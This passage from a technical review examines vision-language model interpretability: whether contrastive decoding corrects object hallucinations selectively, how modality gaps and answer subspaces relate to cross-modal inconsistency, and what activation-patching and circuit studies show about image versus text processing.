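Bendre and colleagues also used two probes to find the layers where the relevant information appears. By layer 8, one probe could detect whether the object was present. The other, fitted only on questions about absent objects, predicted by layer 12 whether the model would wrongly answer "Yes". VCD's shift peaked later, at layer 19. A change made at one layer carries through to the output, so the layer with the largest shift need not be where the correction happens. Bendre and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from the peak that VCD acts too late. The selectivity score is better evidence because it compares the two kinds of answer directly, and they calculated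 it at every layer.

Their last measure is whether the noisy run's outputs distinguish present objects from absent ones. The shift can make this distinction even when the noisy run doesn't, contrary to what they argue, because the shift also contains the clean run's margin. Suppose the clean run gives a correct "Yes" a margin of 4 and a hallucinated "Yes" a margin of 1, and the noisy run gives both a margin of 0. The shifts are then 4 and 1. The hallucination gets the smaller shift, so the selectivity score is a perfect 1, although the noisy run's margins carry no information about the image. Contrastive decoding doubles both margins, so the hallucinated answer is still "Yes".

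A high selectivity score can therefore come entirely from the model's original confidence, so the above-chance scores of ICD and SID don't by themselves show that the contrast adds information. To show that, a study would have to compare each method's score with the score from the clean margin alone.

### Could the test have missed a real correction?

A score near 0.5 is informative only if the test would have detected a selective fix. To check this, Bendre and colleagues create an artificial fix by using a probe to estimate how likely each object is to be absent and lowering the "Yes" margin in proportion. They first score this artificial shift with the same calculation. They then add increasing amounts of it to VCD's real shift and record the smallest amount that the test detects. The second check is more useful, because a shift built to predict absence is almost certain to score well on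 a test of absence.

The probe for object presence reached an AUC of 0.99, which is probably too high. If accurate, it would mean that the model holds nearly everything a selective fix needs. POPE's three splits share their questions about present objects, so the 3,453 correct answers are 1,151 questions counted three times. Bendre and colleagues fitted the probe on four-fifths of the answers and scored it on the rest, in rotation. If they assigned the copies at random, about 96% of the correct answers had an identical copy in the fitting data. A LLaVA-1.5-7B hidden state has 4,096 numbers, enough for a linear probe to memorise a set of this size.

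The probe may also have relied on which object the question names, because the popular and adversarial splits favour certain absent objects. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) describes a design that avoids this problem by keeping the question fixed on one object and varying the image, so the name can't reveal the answer. The design also places probes at the vision encoder and the projector as well as in the backbone, which shows whether information about the object was lost before it reached the language model.

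Wrong labels also pull the selectivity score toward 0.5. The corrections by Neuhaus and Hein imply that about 77 of the 4,500 questions about supposedly absent objects name something that is in the photograph. If the model said "Yes" to all of them, 30% of the 257 answers counted as hallucinations were correct. When a share $a$ of one group and a share $b$ of the other belong in the opposite group, and are otherwise typical of it, the score's distance from 0.5 is multiplied by $1 - a - b$. With $a$ at 30% and $b$ at 10%, VCD's true score would be about 0.54, still close to chance. The scores for ICD and SID would rise to between 0.73 and 0.82, so the label errors affect those two much more.

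### A single constant does as well

If VCD moves all answers by roughly the same amount, then adding one fixed number to every margin should have the same effect without running the model a second time. Bendre and colleagues test this by trying a range of constants and conclude that VCD amounts to a uniform shift.

One of the sham methods from Yin and colleagues changes "No" to "Yes" when the two probabilities are less than 0.5 apart. If the probabilities sum to 1, the method answers "Yes" whenever "Yes" has at least a 25% chance, which is the same as adding a constant 1.10 to every margin. The table compares this constant with the real methods for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The counts are calculated from the published percentages and answer changes, and cover 4,500 questions about present objects and 4,500 about absent ones.

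| Method | Correct "Yes" answers | False "Yes" answers | False "Yes" answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 3,452 | 261 | – |
| VCD | 3,754 | 545 | 6 |
| SID | 3,653 | 453 | 19 |
| ICD | 3,379 | 227 | at least 34 |
| Constant of 1.10 | 3,830 | 545 | 0 |

VCD corrected six of the model's 261 hallucinations and introduced 290 new ones. The constant produced exactly as many false "Yes" answers as VCD but 76 more correct ones, or about 25 more if each repeated question counts once. So VCD's second run required extra computation without improving on a lower threshold.

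SID does no better by this comparison, despite its selectivity score. Applying the constant to a random two-thirds of the questions would give about as many false "Yes" answers as SID and about 55 more correct ones. ICD moves in the other direction, removing 13% of the false "Yes" answers and 2% of the correct ones. This difference may not be specific to ICD, because if hallucinated answers have smaller margins, subtracting a constant would also remove a larger share of them than of the correct ones. Checking this requires comparing ICD with a negative constant that leaves the same number of false "Yes" answers.

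The constant also explains why VCD's changes from "No" to "Yes" were correct more often than chance, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of better vision. VCD's changes were correct 53.8% of the time and the constant's 57.1%, while changing "No" answers at random would have been correct 19.8% of the time. The constant changes only answers that were already close to "Yes", and these are wrong more often than other "No" answers.

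### Captions

A caption has no single yes/no decision, so Bendre and colleagues examined the model's ten most likely tokens at each generation step. They picked out the tokens that named objects and used COCO's labels to sort them into present and hallucinated ones. They then measured how much the contrast changed each token's logit and found that it often raised the logits of hallucinated objects.

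That finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A hallucinated word becomes more likely only if its logit rises more than those of competing words. A second experiment addresses this better by measuring probabilities. For 500 images, Bendre and colleagues selected the generation steps where the model's most likely token was an object. Among the top five tokens at each step, they added up the probabilities of objects present in the image and, separately, those of hallucinated objects. If "kettle" is present and has 60%, while "fridge" is hallucinated and has 20%, the present object holds three-quarters of the total. A working fix should increase that share, but contrastive decoding had almost no effect on it.

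The finished captions got worse. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores. The last column measures how closely captions match human-written ones on NoCaps, another set of images.

| Method | Captions with an absent object | Absent objects among those mentioned | Match with human captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 13.9% | 106.5 |
| VCD | 55.0% | 15.6% | 85.0 |
| SID | 54.2% | 15.1% | 88.8 |

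VCD and SID also made captions worse in Yin and colleagues' test, which had a much lower baseline, so whether they help or hurt doesn't seem to depend on the set-up.

Bendre and colleagues next replaced the degraded run with random noise added to the logits. The noise contains no information about what the language prior would produce, yet the CHAIR results were similar to those of contrastive decoding. A CHAIR score of this size can therefore occur without a hallucination-specific signal, though this doesn't prove that the contrast is itself random.

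They also tested the plausibility constraint without any contrast, by comparing the wording of answers on LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. They measured overlap as the number of distinct tokens two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. As they tightened the constraint, sampled answers became steadily more similar to the greedy answer. This is inevitable at the strictest setting, where only the most probable token remains, but even at the ordinary setting of 0.1, the constraint affected VCD's answers more than the contrast did. Ordinary sampling is therefore a problematic baseline for open-ended answers as well as for POPE.

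### How far the result extends

The layer-by-layer figures come from one 2023 model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Bendre and colleagues also ran the POPE comparison on the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. There, VCD barely changed accuracy and raised the share of "Yes" answers on COCO by less than one percentage point, compared with five to eight points for LLaVA. VCD may not harm newer models as it does LLaVA, but it showed no clear benefit on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The code isn't public yet, so other researchers can't easily repeat the measurements on more models.

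The VCD result also may not apply to every contrastive method. ICD and SID show some selectivity that is still unexplained, and the layer experiment didn't include AvisC, which did best in Chen and colleagues' multiple-choice test.

Contrastive decoding can fail in the same way when the model should decline to answer. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) examines questions where the instructions let the model say that it can't tell. The model also follows that instruction in the degraded run, so the subtraction penalises declining along with whatever else the two runs have in common. Suppose "can't tell" leads the best guess by 1 with the clear image and by 3 with the degraded one. The corrected lead is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, so the model guesses.

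A selective fix seems possible in principle. *CLOSE* (2026) reports that hidden states separate real from hallucinated objects best around the middle of the network, in recent models such as Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B as well as older ones. The hidden states also carry information beyond the model's confidence. *CLOSE* asked LLaVA-1.5-7B whether each object it had mentioned was really there, and grouped the objects by how strongly it answered yes. Within a group, the remaining differences in confidence separated real from hallucinated objects with an AUC of only 0.50–0.77, and adding the hidden states raised this to 0.65–0.86. *TruthLens* (2026) similarly finds a clear separation in the hidden states that largely disappears from the output probabilities, which are all that contrastive decoding can use.

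A detector built on these signals could flag doubtful objects for checking. Using the signals to correct the model is harder, because researchers can read a signal that the model does not use, as Cho and Park found in omni models.

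## Comparing how the same content is represented in two modalities

A model may give different answers to the same question because it represents the content differently in each modality. If a typed maths problem and a screenshot of it produce very different hidden states, the later layers effectively receive different inputs. Van Sprang and colleagues suggest that this explains the disagreements they found with REST, because text and image representations occupy separate regions of the space the model uses for both.

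If that is right, models that represent the same content more similarly across modalities should be more consistent, and changing a representation in one modality should change the answer. Van Sprang and colleagues tested the first prediction by comparing models. Cho and Park did something close to testing the second inside three omni models, with audio and images instead of text and images.

### The modality gap in CLIP

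The idea of separate regions comes from research on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a vector of length 1, called an embedding. Training pulls the embeddings of an image and its caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. CLIP compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors.

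A photograph of a dog and the caption "a dog" might therefore be expected to end up side by side. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found instead that all the images lay in one region and all the captions in another. This was the first description of the modality gap. They measured it by subtracting the average caption embedding from the average image embedding:

$$\vec{\Delta}_{\mathrm{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

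Here $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ is the embedding of its caption. For 5,000 captioned photographs, the gap had a length of 0.82, on a scale from 0, where the averages coincide, to a maximum of 2.

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to two causes. The first is that even an untrained network squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone. In one image network with random weights, the outputs for pairs of inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. When the researchers gave the same data to 25 copies of a network with different random weights, each copy produced a different cone. Two encoders' outputs therefore start out in different regions even if the encoders receive the same kind of input.

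The second cause is that CLIP's training keeps image and text embeddings apart. When Liang and colleagues shifted a trained model's image and text embeddings towards each other, the training loss went up. They also trained a CLIP model from scratch after removing nearly all of the initial gap, and training produced a gap of 0.75, compared with 1.30 after an ordinary start.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remains in an idealised setting without the cone effect, and attributes it to contrastive training alone. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including insufficient training and biased training data. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes the gap as still common in models like CLIP.

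It isn't clear that the gap does any harm. Liang and colleagues varied its size and tested CLIP on five image classification tasks. A larger gap worked best on three tasks and a smaller one on the other two. The improvements ranged from less than 0.1 to 2.4 percentage points, but the smallest mean little because Liang and colleagues report the best size for each task. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* notes that in two studies, narrowing the gap after training sometimes lowered performance. Van Sprang and colleagues cite another study in which making the encoders share parameters narrowed the gap and improved results, but sharing parameters also changed how the model learned.

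A gap between image and text embeddings in CLIP doesn't establish that there is one inside a multimodal language model. Many of these models use an image encoder like CLIP's, but the projector that follows it can add the same vector to every visual token, so it can cancel a fixed offset if training favours that. To find out whether a gap remains, researchers have to measure the hidden states of the language model backbone.

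### Matching images to words in the backbone

Van Sprang and colleagues did this for the open models in their comparison, of which there were 11 at most. They used a measure from earlier work on multimodal models:

1. Take 1,000 samples from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Give the model each photograph, its label as typed text, and a picture of the written label, with prompts that should lead to the same reply each time.
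2. At each layer, average the vectors of the image tokens into one vector, and do the same for the text tokens.
3. Match each image to the text with the highest cosine similarity, and count how often this is its own label. Repeat in the other direction, from text to images.
4. Keep the score from the layer where the matching works best.
5. Compare these scores with each model's Render-Equivalence Rate, the share of REST questions that it answers alike in every form.

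The positive correlation was clearest when van Sprang and colleagues paired typed labels with photographs or with pictures of the written labels. The pictures of written labels generally matched the typed labels better than the photographs did.

Contrary to the paper's explanation, the matching score doesn't measure the modality gap. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first is 1 for a kettle and −1 for a fridge, and the second is 3 for an image and −3 for text. A picture of a kettle is then (1, 3), the word "kettle" is (1, −3) and the word "fridge" is (−1, −3). The picture's cosine similarity is higher with "kettle" (−0.8) than with "fridge" (−1), so it matches the right word. A picture of a fridge also matches its own word, so the score is perfect even though images and text are far apart.

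The reverse is possible too. If the second number were always 0 and pictures had the opposite sign from words, the two averages would coincide, leaving no gap, but every picture would match the wrong word. A high score therefore shows that a model distinguishes objects in similar ways in both modalities. This is a different property from the distance between the averages, and it may well matter more for consistency.

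General ability could also explain the correlation. Van Sprang and colleagues note that the matching score is known to correlate with performance on multimodal tasks, and more accurate models have a higher Render-Equivalence Rate by chance alone. With so few models, several from the same families, it would be hard to separate the effect of similar representations from that of general ability.

Another limitation is that the matching didn't use REST questions, which Van Sprang and colleagues excluded to keep the two measurements separate. A model that matches a photograph of a kettle to the word "kettle" may still process "2A + B = 15" differently as an image than as text. Taking the best layer also hides any divergence in later layers.

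The chess results show that a model's consistency can depend heavily on the task. The models answered yes/no questions about positions shown as a photograph, a diagram or text. InternVL3-14B was far more consistent than Gemma-3-4B on REST (78.4% versus 53.9%), but the two were almost level on chess (58.5% versus 59.0%). A single similarity score for each model can't explain both results.

Van Sprang and colleagues suggest that future work could test for a causal effect by training a model to make its representations of the same content in two modalities more alike, then checking whether its consistency improves. Such a test would need a comparison model trained on the same data without that objective, since extra training alone could improve consistency.

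### Separating the answer from everything else

A hidden state contains information about the modality, the content and the answer, so an overall similarity score can't show which of these differs. Cho and Park separated the information about the answer from the other two. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma-4-E4B and MiniCPM-o 4.5 on two groups of tasks from XModBench, labelled "external" (1,350 items) and "spatial" (465 items). Across the six combinations of model and task group, the audio and image answers differed on 23% to 70% of items.

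Their method relies on projection. In a two-dimensional example, a hidden state consists of the numbers 2 and 1, drawn as a point two units to the right and one unit up. A probe can read the model's answer along a line through the origin that goes 0.6 units right for every 0.8 units up. A perpendicular from the point meets that line at (1.2, 1.6). This is the point's projection onto the line, and it holds everything the state contains in that direction. Subtracting it from the point leaves a remainder of (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the line.

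The line is a subspace with one dimension, and two directions would give a plane, which has two. Cho and Park's "Answer Subspace" has three dimensions, within a hidden state of thousands of numbers. To find it, they trained a linear probe at each layer to predict which letter (A, B, C or D) the model chose, whether or not it was correct. The probe has a set of weights for each letter, but only the differences between the four scores matter, so three directions are enough. If $Q$ holds these directions, at right angles to each other and each of length 1, the remainder of a hidden state $h$ is

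$$r = h - QQ^{\top}h$$

At the final layer, the letter decoded from the Answer Subspace matched the model's choice 94% to nearly 100% of the time, even on items where the audio and image answers differed. This match is almost guaranteed, because the model's output layer also picks the letter using weighted sums of the final hidden state. Moving the answer options to different letters provided a more useful check. Some models followed the content to its new letter and others often kept the old letter, but the decoded letter matched the model's new choice 95–99% of the time. The subspace therefore encodes the letter the model is about to choose.

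Cho and Park then trained a second probe to predict whether the two answers would differ. They gave it the remainder of the audio state, the remainder of the image state and the difference between the two. This probe had three sets of weights, and they found the two directions that captured most of the variation in those weights. A third direction added little. Repeating the procedure on resampled items gave similar but not identical directions.

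The second probe predicted disagreement only moderately well. At the final layer, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on agreements and on disagreements) was 66–73%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same kind of probe scored 50–65% when given only the Answer Subspace. Cho and Park conclude that the information predicting disagreement lies mainly outside that subspace.

This conclusion holds only for linear probes, which can't detect whether two letters are the same. If the two options are coded as 0 and 1, the model's two answers match in (0, 0) and (1, 1) and differ in (0, 1) and (1, 0). No weighted sum of the two numbers separates the matching pairs from the differing ones. Decoding both letters from the Answer Subspace and comparing them would work much better. Based on the published decoding accuracies, this method would detect disagreement with a balanced accuracy of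 at least 91% in all six combinations.

Reading off the two answers and comparing them doesn't explain why they differ, but it does show that the signal outside the Answer Subspace isn't the main record of disagreement in the hidden states. That signal more likely accompanies disagreement.

### Readable and causally effective information

Information in a hidden state is causally effective if changing it changes what the model does. The fact that a probe can read the information doesn't show that it is causally effective.

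To test which directions had a causal effect, Cho and Park added a vector to the hidden state at the answer position, about three-quarters of the way through the backbone, and let the remaining layers run as usual. In the Answer Subspace, they moved the state from the region of its current letter towards the region of the next letter. In the predictive subspace, they moved it from the average for agreements towards the average for disagreements. As a control, they moved it within a random two-dimensional subspace.

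They measured each shift in standard deviations of the states' natural spread within that subspace. The table shows the range across the six combinations of model and task. The last two columns cover a separate experiment on items where the audio and image answers originally agreed.

| Shift | Answers changed: Answer Subspace | Answers changed: predictive directions | Answers changed: random directions | Disagreement created: one modality moved | Disagreement created: both moved |
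|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2–11% | 0–1% | 0–0.5% | 0–5% | 3–20% |
| 5 | 8–28% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–22% | 8–33% |
| 10 | 17–81% | 0–2% | 0–1.5% | 2–87% | 18–55% |
| 20 | 49–99.5% | 0–3% | 0.5–4.5% | 37–100% | 7–60% |
| 40 | 83–100% | 0–5% | 0.5–9% | 77–100% | 5–25% |

The predictive directions had no more effect than random ones, even though the shift changed the model's internal states as intended. In a check on 40 items, the probe classified every shifted state as a disagreement, yet none of the model's answers changed. Later layers shrank the shift from 40 standard deviations to about 4, and Cho and Park couldn't tell whether the model was actively correcting it.

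The effect of the shift also depended on the layer. When Cho and Park made the largest Answer Subspace shift at an earlier layer, before the answer was readable, the shift changed at most 3% of answers.

The contrast between the two subspaces is less sharp than the bottom row suggests, because a standard deviation is a different distance in each. For Qwen2.5-Omni on the external tasks, it was 7.24 units in the Answer Subspace and 0.84 in the predictive one. The largest predictive shift, at 40 standard deviations, was therefore only about 34 units long, and it changed 1.5% of answers. An Answer Subspace shift of similar length (36 units, or 5 standard deviations) changed 9%. The answer directions still had more effect, but the gap was much smaller than at 40 standard deviations, where the figures were 98% and 1.5%.

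The shifts large enough to change most answers were also far larger than the differences that occur naturally. When the audio and image answers disagreed, the two states were typically 2.1–2.9 standard deviations apart in the Answer Subspace. A shift of 2 standard deviations changed only 2–11% of answers. The natural distances may come from a different layer, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but small changes at this point evidently have little effect on the model's answers.

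Removing a subspace had little effect on the choice of letter, changing at most 9 of 240 answers in any version of the test, including the removal of the Answer Subspace. Removing the Answer Subspace significantly changed the top letter's lead over the runner-up in five of the six combinations, while removing the predictive directions had no clear effect beyond that of removing random ones. Cho and Park don't base any claims on this test, partly because the removals took away different amounts of the hidden state. Still, if the answer had existed only in the three answer directions, removing them should have changed far more answers. The model may be able to recover the answer from other directions or other token positions.

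### Creating disagreement

At the largest shift, moving the answer in only one modality made the two modalities disagree on 77–100% of items. This adds little to the earlier finding that such a shift changes 83–100% of answers, because the untouched modality's answer never changed. Whenever the shifted modality's answer changed, the two answers disagreed by definition.

The same limitation applies to natural disagreements. Cho and Park found that the audio and image states were typically 1.9 to 5.3 times as far apart in the Answer Subspace when the answers differed as when they agreed. But that subspace encodes the chosen letter, so two states that lead to different letters have to lie in different parts of it. The greater distance therefore shows where the disagreement is expressed but doesn't identify its cause.

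Applying the same shift to both modalities is more informative. At its largest, the shift created disagreement on only 5–25% of items, so it usually moved the audio and image answers to the same new letter. This suggests that when the model chooses an option, both modalities encode the answer along largely the same directions. A shared shift probably wouldn't work so reliably if images and audio were still in completely separate regions with unrelated codes.

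In all six combinations, moving both modalities by 2 or 5 standard deviations created more disagreement than moving one. Cho and Park explain that the same shift changes the answer in one modality more easily than in the other. For Qwen2.5-Omni on the external tasks, a shift of 10 standard deviations created disagreement on 1.7% of items when they moved one modality and on 18.3% when they moved both. The second modality's answer must therefore have changed on at least 16% of items, so the result at moderate shifts depends heavily on which modality they move.

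### Can a fixed gap explain which answers differ?

The gap explanation is simplest if one modality's representations are always displaced from the other's by the same amount. Cho and Park looked for such a displacement by training another probe to tell whether a hidden state came from audio or an image. The probe was right every time, so the two modalities are separable even at the answer position. But the directions that predict disagreement were nearly perpendicular (within about four degrees) to the axis that separates the modalities.

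That fits badly with a simple gap explanation, but the angle alone is weak evidence because almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Cho and Park also point out that information about modality can still be partly read from the predictive subspace.

In another check, removing the average difference between the audio and image states changed the disagreement probe's accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. This was almost inevitable because the probe receives both states for every item. A fixed difference between them is the same whether or not the answers agree, so it can't help distinguish the two cases.

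The reasoning behind that check is a better argument against the simple explanation than the result. A fixed gap can't explain why a model gives matching answers to one question and different answers to the next unless it combines with something that varies between questions. For example, if audio always shifted the state slightly towards option A, the answer would change only on questions where A was already a close second.

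For that to happen, part of the gap would have to lie along the answer directions. The axis that separates the modalities is nearly perpendicular to those directions too, with a cosine of at most 0.065, but a long enough gap could still have a meaningful effect. If the gap were 40 units long, a cosine of 0.065 would give a shift of 2.6 units towards a different answer.

None of this rules out the version of the explanation that van Sprang and colleagues' matching score supports, in which the way a model tells items apart differs more between modalities. Cho and Park compared audio with images, so their results also don't directly test the differences between text and images that REST measures.

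### Item difficulty

The main alternative explanation is that the predictive directions reflect how difficult or ambiguous a question is. On a hard question, a model often assigns similar probabilities to several answers, so even a small change in the input may change which one it gives. Its answers to such questions would be inconsistent more often, whatever the modality. Cho and Park acknowledge this possibility and say they haven't established what the directions represent.

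Cho and Park ruled out one simple shortcut, in which the probe learns only that the model's answers in the two modalities differ more often when its audio answer is, say, C. When they compared only items with the same audio answer, balanced accuracy was still 67–73%. But this doesn't control for difficulty, since two questions with the same answer can differ greatly in how hard they are.

Some of their other results hint that difficulty plays a role. For Qwen2.5-Omni on the external tasks, an Answer Subspace shift of 10 standard deviations changed 55% of answers on items where the modalities originally disagreed and 16% where they agreed. On the disagreements, the decoded answer also settled later, at 57% of the backbone's depth instead of 50%. Both results would be expected if the disagreements were close decisions. But in two of the six combinations, the shift changed answers slightly more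 often on the agreements, and the groups were as small as 30 items.

A comparison within one modality could help settle the question. Researchers could give the model two recordings of the same evidence, with small differences in volume or background noise, and test whether the predictive directions also identify the items on which the model's two answers differ. If they do so just as well, they probably reflect difficulty. If they predict disagreement only between audio and images, they are more likely to contain something specific to the change of modality.

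## Finding where image and text processing diverge

Comparing hidden states can show that a model represents an image and its text equivalent differently, but not which differences affect the answer. Activation patching tests this by copying some activations from one run into the other and checking whether the answer changes. Repeating the test at each layer and position shows where the model carries the information that determines the answer.

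### How activation patching works

Suppose a photograph shows a kettle on a kitchen counter, and a second photograph is the same except that a toaster has replaced the kettle. The question is "What is on the counter?" In the procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe, this takes three runs:

1. **Clean run:** give the model the kettle photograph and save its activations.
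2. **Corrupted run:** give it the toaster photograph.
3. **Patched run:** give it the toaster photograph again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

Suppose the logit of "kettle" minus the logit of "toaster" is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, calculate the share of the answer that the patch restores as

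$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2-(-1)}{4-(-1)} = \frac{3}{5} = 60\%$$

where LD is the logit difference. The 5 is the total effect of changing the photograph. The 3 is the indirect effect, the part that passes through the patched component.

The shares for different components needn't add up to 100%. For example, if either of two attention heads can carry "kettle" to the answer position on its own, restoring either one restores 100%, so their shares add up to 200%. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) notes that direct and indirect effects may not sum to the total effect in a non-linear model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses "total effect" and "direct effect" for changes to a component instead of the input. The total effect includes everything that later components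 do in response, while the direct effect is only what the component contributes straight to the output.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of the patch matters. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether the clean activations are sufficient to restore the answer, and copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones are necessary. If two heads are interchangeable, breaking one in the clean run does little because the other takes over. If the model needs both heads, breaking either one ruins the answer, but restoring only one doesn't help.

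A late layer can have a high restoration score even if earlier layers did the relevant computation. Its saved activation comes from a run in which every earlier layer processed the kettle photograph, so the activation may already contain their result.

A patch that damages the model can also seem to restore it. If a patch only makes the two answers equally likely, the logit difference rises from −1 to 0, which counts as 20% restored. Heimersheim and Nanda still prefer the logit difference to other measures, but recommend checking the two logits separately.

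### Noise or a matched image

Researchers can corrupt the input by adding random noise or by substituting a matched alternative, such as the toaster photograph. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches in text-only models. When they looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as when they replaced the subject with a similar one. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, the matched replacement gave the sharper result. Noise also made one attention head seem to hurt performance on a task, although earlier work had found that the head helps.

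Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing because it is unlike anything in the training data. They recommend matched replacements, which also make the result easier to interpret because patching finds only the components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. The kettle and toaster photographs reveal components that process the object on the counter. A noise image also removes the counter, the kitchen and every sign that the input is a photograph, so a component that responds to any of these may appear important.

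### Paths and circuits

An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the changed activation, while path patching sends the change to only one chosen component. Suppose a head that reads the image influences the answer, and a second head reads the first head's output. Path patching can show whether the first head affects the answer only through the second or also directly.

A circuit is a small set of components that together account for most of the model's behaviour on a task. To test a proposed circuit, researchers keep its activations and replace all the others with activations from a run on a different prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

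$$F = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{circuit}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{none}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{none}}}$$

where "full" is the intact model and "none" is the model with every component replaced. If the logit difference is 4 for the full model, −1 with everything replaced and 3 with only the circuit kept, faithfulness is 4/5, or 80%.

### Different components for the same task

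Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, compared the circuits that three open models use for text and images. They prepared five tasks in both forms:

- counting objects of one type in a list or a picture;
- solving a calculation with two numbers, typed or shown as a picture;
- naming the colour of an object from its place in a row;
- answering a question about a person or landmark, given a name or a photograph;
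- deciding whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral.

The models were usually more accurate with text than with images, but Pixtral was more accurate with images on two tasks. The table shows each model's accuracy with text minus its accuracy with images, in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 8.4 | −16.8 | 15.9 |
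| Arithmetic | 31.6 | 3.0 | 11.5 |
| Colour by position | 12.6 | −3.2 | 30.1 |
| Factual recall | 5.4 | 38.4 | 14.2 |
| Sentiment | 4.8 | 28.6 | 6.1 |

Because patching every component separately would have taken too many runs, Nikankin and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates each patch's effect from gradients (how quickly the logit difference changes as an activation changes). They ranked attention heads and individual feed-forward neurons by this estimate, then took the smallest top-ranked set with a faithfulness above 80% as the circuit. They divided each circuit into three parts: the data positions (the image or its text equivalent), the query positions (the question) and the last position, where the model generates its answer.

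The text and image circuits shared about 18% of their components on average. This score is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either, corrected for chance. Overlap was almost zero at the data positions, 12% at the query positions and 38% at the last position. The measure makes overlap look small. Without the correction, two circuits of equal size that score 18% have about 30% of their components in common. If one circuit is twice as large as the other, the score can't exceed 50%, even when the larger contains all of the smaller. The image circuits were larger in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

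Nikankin and colleagues compared the overlap between text and image circuits with that of random circuits, but not with the overlap between two circuits found from different text prompts. If two text circuits for counting shared only 40% of their components, for example, the 18% overlap between the text and image circuits would be less striking.

### Which parts can be exchanged

Two sets of components can do the same job without overlapping. To test for this, Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts between the image and text circuits. For example, they ran a typed prompt with the text circuit's data and answer parts and the image circuit's components at the query positions. If faithfulness stayed high, the components found with images also worked for text.

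Swapping the query or answer parts had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping the data parts reduced it to the level of random components. The models therefore seem to have several sets of components that can process the question and produce the answer, while the components that process a picture can't replace those that process the equivalent text.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that data processing is the main cause of the performance gap. Exchanging the components doesn't establish that on its own. Components suited to a list of words can be expected to fail on patches of a picture, and two different processes can be equally good. To explain the gap, image processing also has to produce something less useful for the rest of the model.

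### Moving late image states to earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues suspected that the model's representation of the image becomes useful too late. At each layer, they compared every visual token with the tokens of the equivalent text and recorded the highest cosine similarity. The average rose with depth, but mostly after the model had already copied information from the image positions to later ones. The question positions may therefore receive image information before it is in a useful form.

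They tested this with back-patching:

1. Run the model on the image and save the visual tokens' hidden states at a late layer.
2. Run it again on the same image, but insert the saved states at an earlier layer.
3. Let the remaining layers finish as usual.

When the model processes the question, it can then use image states that have already passed through more of the network. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the performance gap.

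The gains were uneven. Pixtral gained 17.8 points on sentiment, while the average gain across the other 14 combinations was about 3.7. On factual recall, Pixtral had a gap of 38.4 points and gained only 2.4.

The smallest gains may come from picking the best of many results. For each model and task, Nikankin and colleagues searched over source layers, destination layers and the number of neighbouring layers to patch, then reported the best setting. For a model with 28 layers, the range they describe allows up to 585 settings. They don't mention choosing the setting on separate prompts from those used to measure the gain. Qwen2-VL-7B's 2.1-point gain on sentiment amounts to about five images out of 245, and such a large search could produce that by luck. The gains of 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, are less likely to be luck.

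Back-patching might help simply because it gives the image more computation. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues also back-patched the text prompts, which gained less than the image prompts in about 79% of cases. But the text prompts often had almost no room to improve. For example, Qwen2-VL-7B already solved 99.2% of the typed calculations, so it could gain at most 0.8 points. Repeating the back-patch on the image prompts lowered accuracy in all but one combination, which is better evidence that extra computation alone isn't what helps. However, repeated patching may also push the hidden states too far from those that occurred in training.

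### Moving early states to late layers

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) patched in the other direction. They asked PaliGemma-3B how many objects were in an image, saved its states at layers 2–4 and inserted them at layers 15–17, the last three of the model's 18 layers. They did this separately for the image and text positions. They measured the change in the output with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

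| Model | Early image states inserted late | Early text states inserted late |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.20 | 34.23 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.01 | 11.36 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 0.28 | 40.89 |

Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that image representations are nearly complete when they enter the backbone and barely change after that, whereas text needs the full depth of the network. In their account, the model processes the text first and retrieves the image information late.

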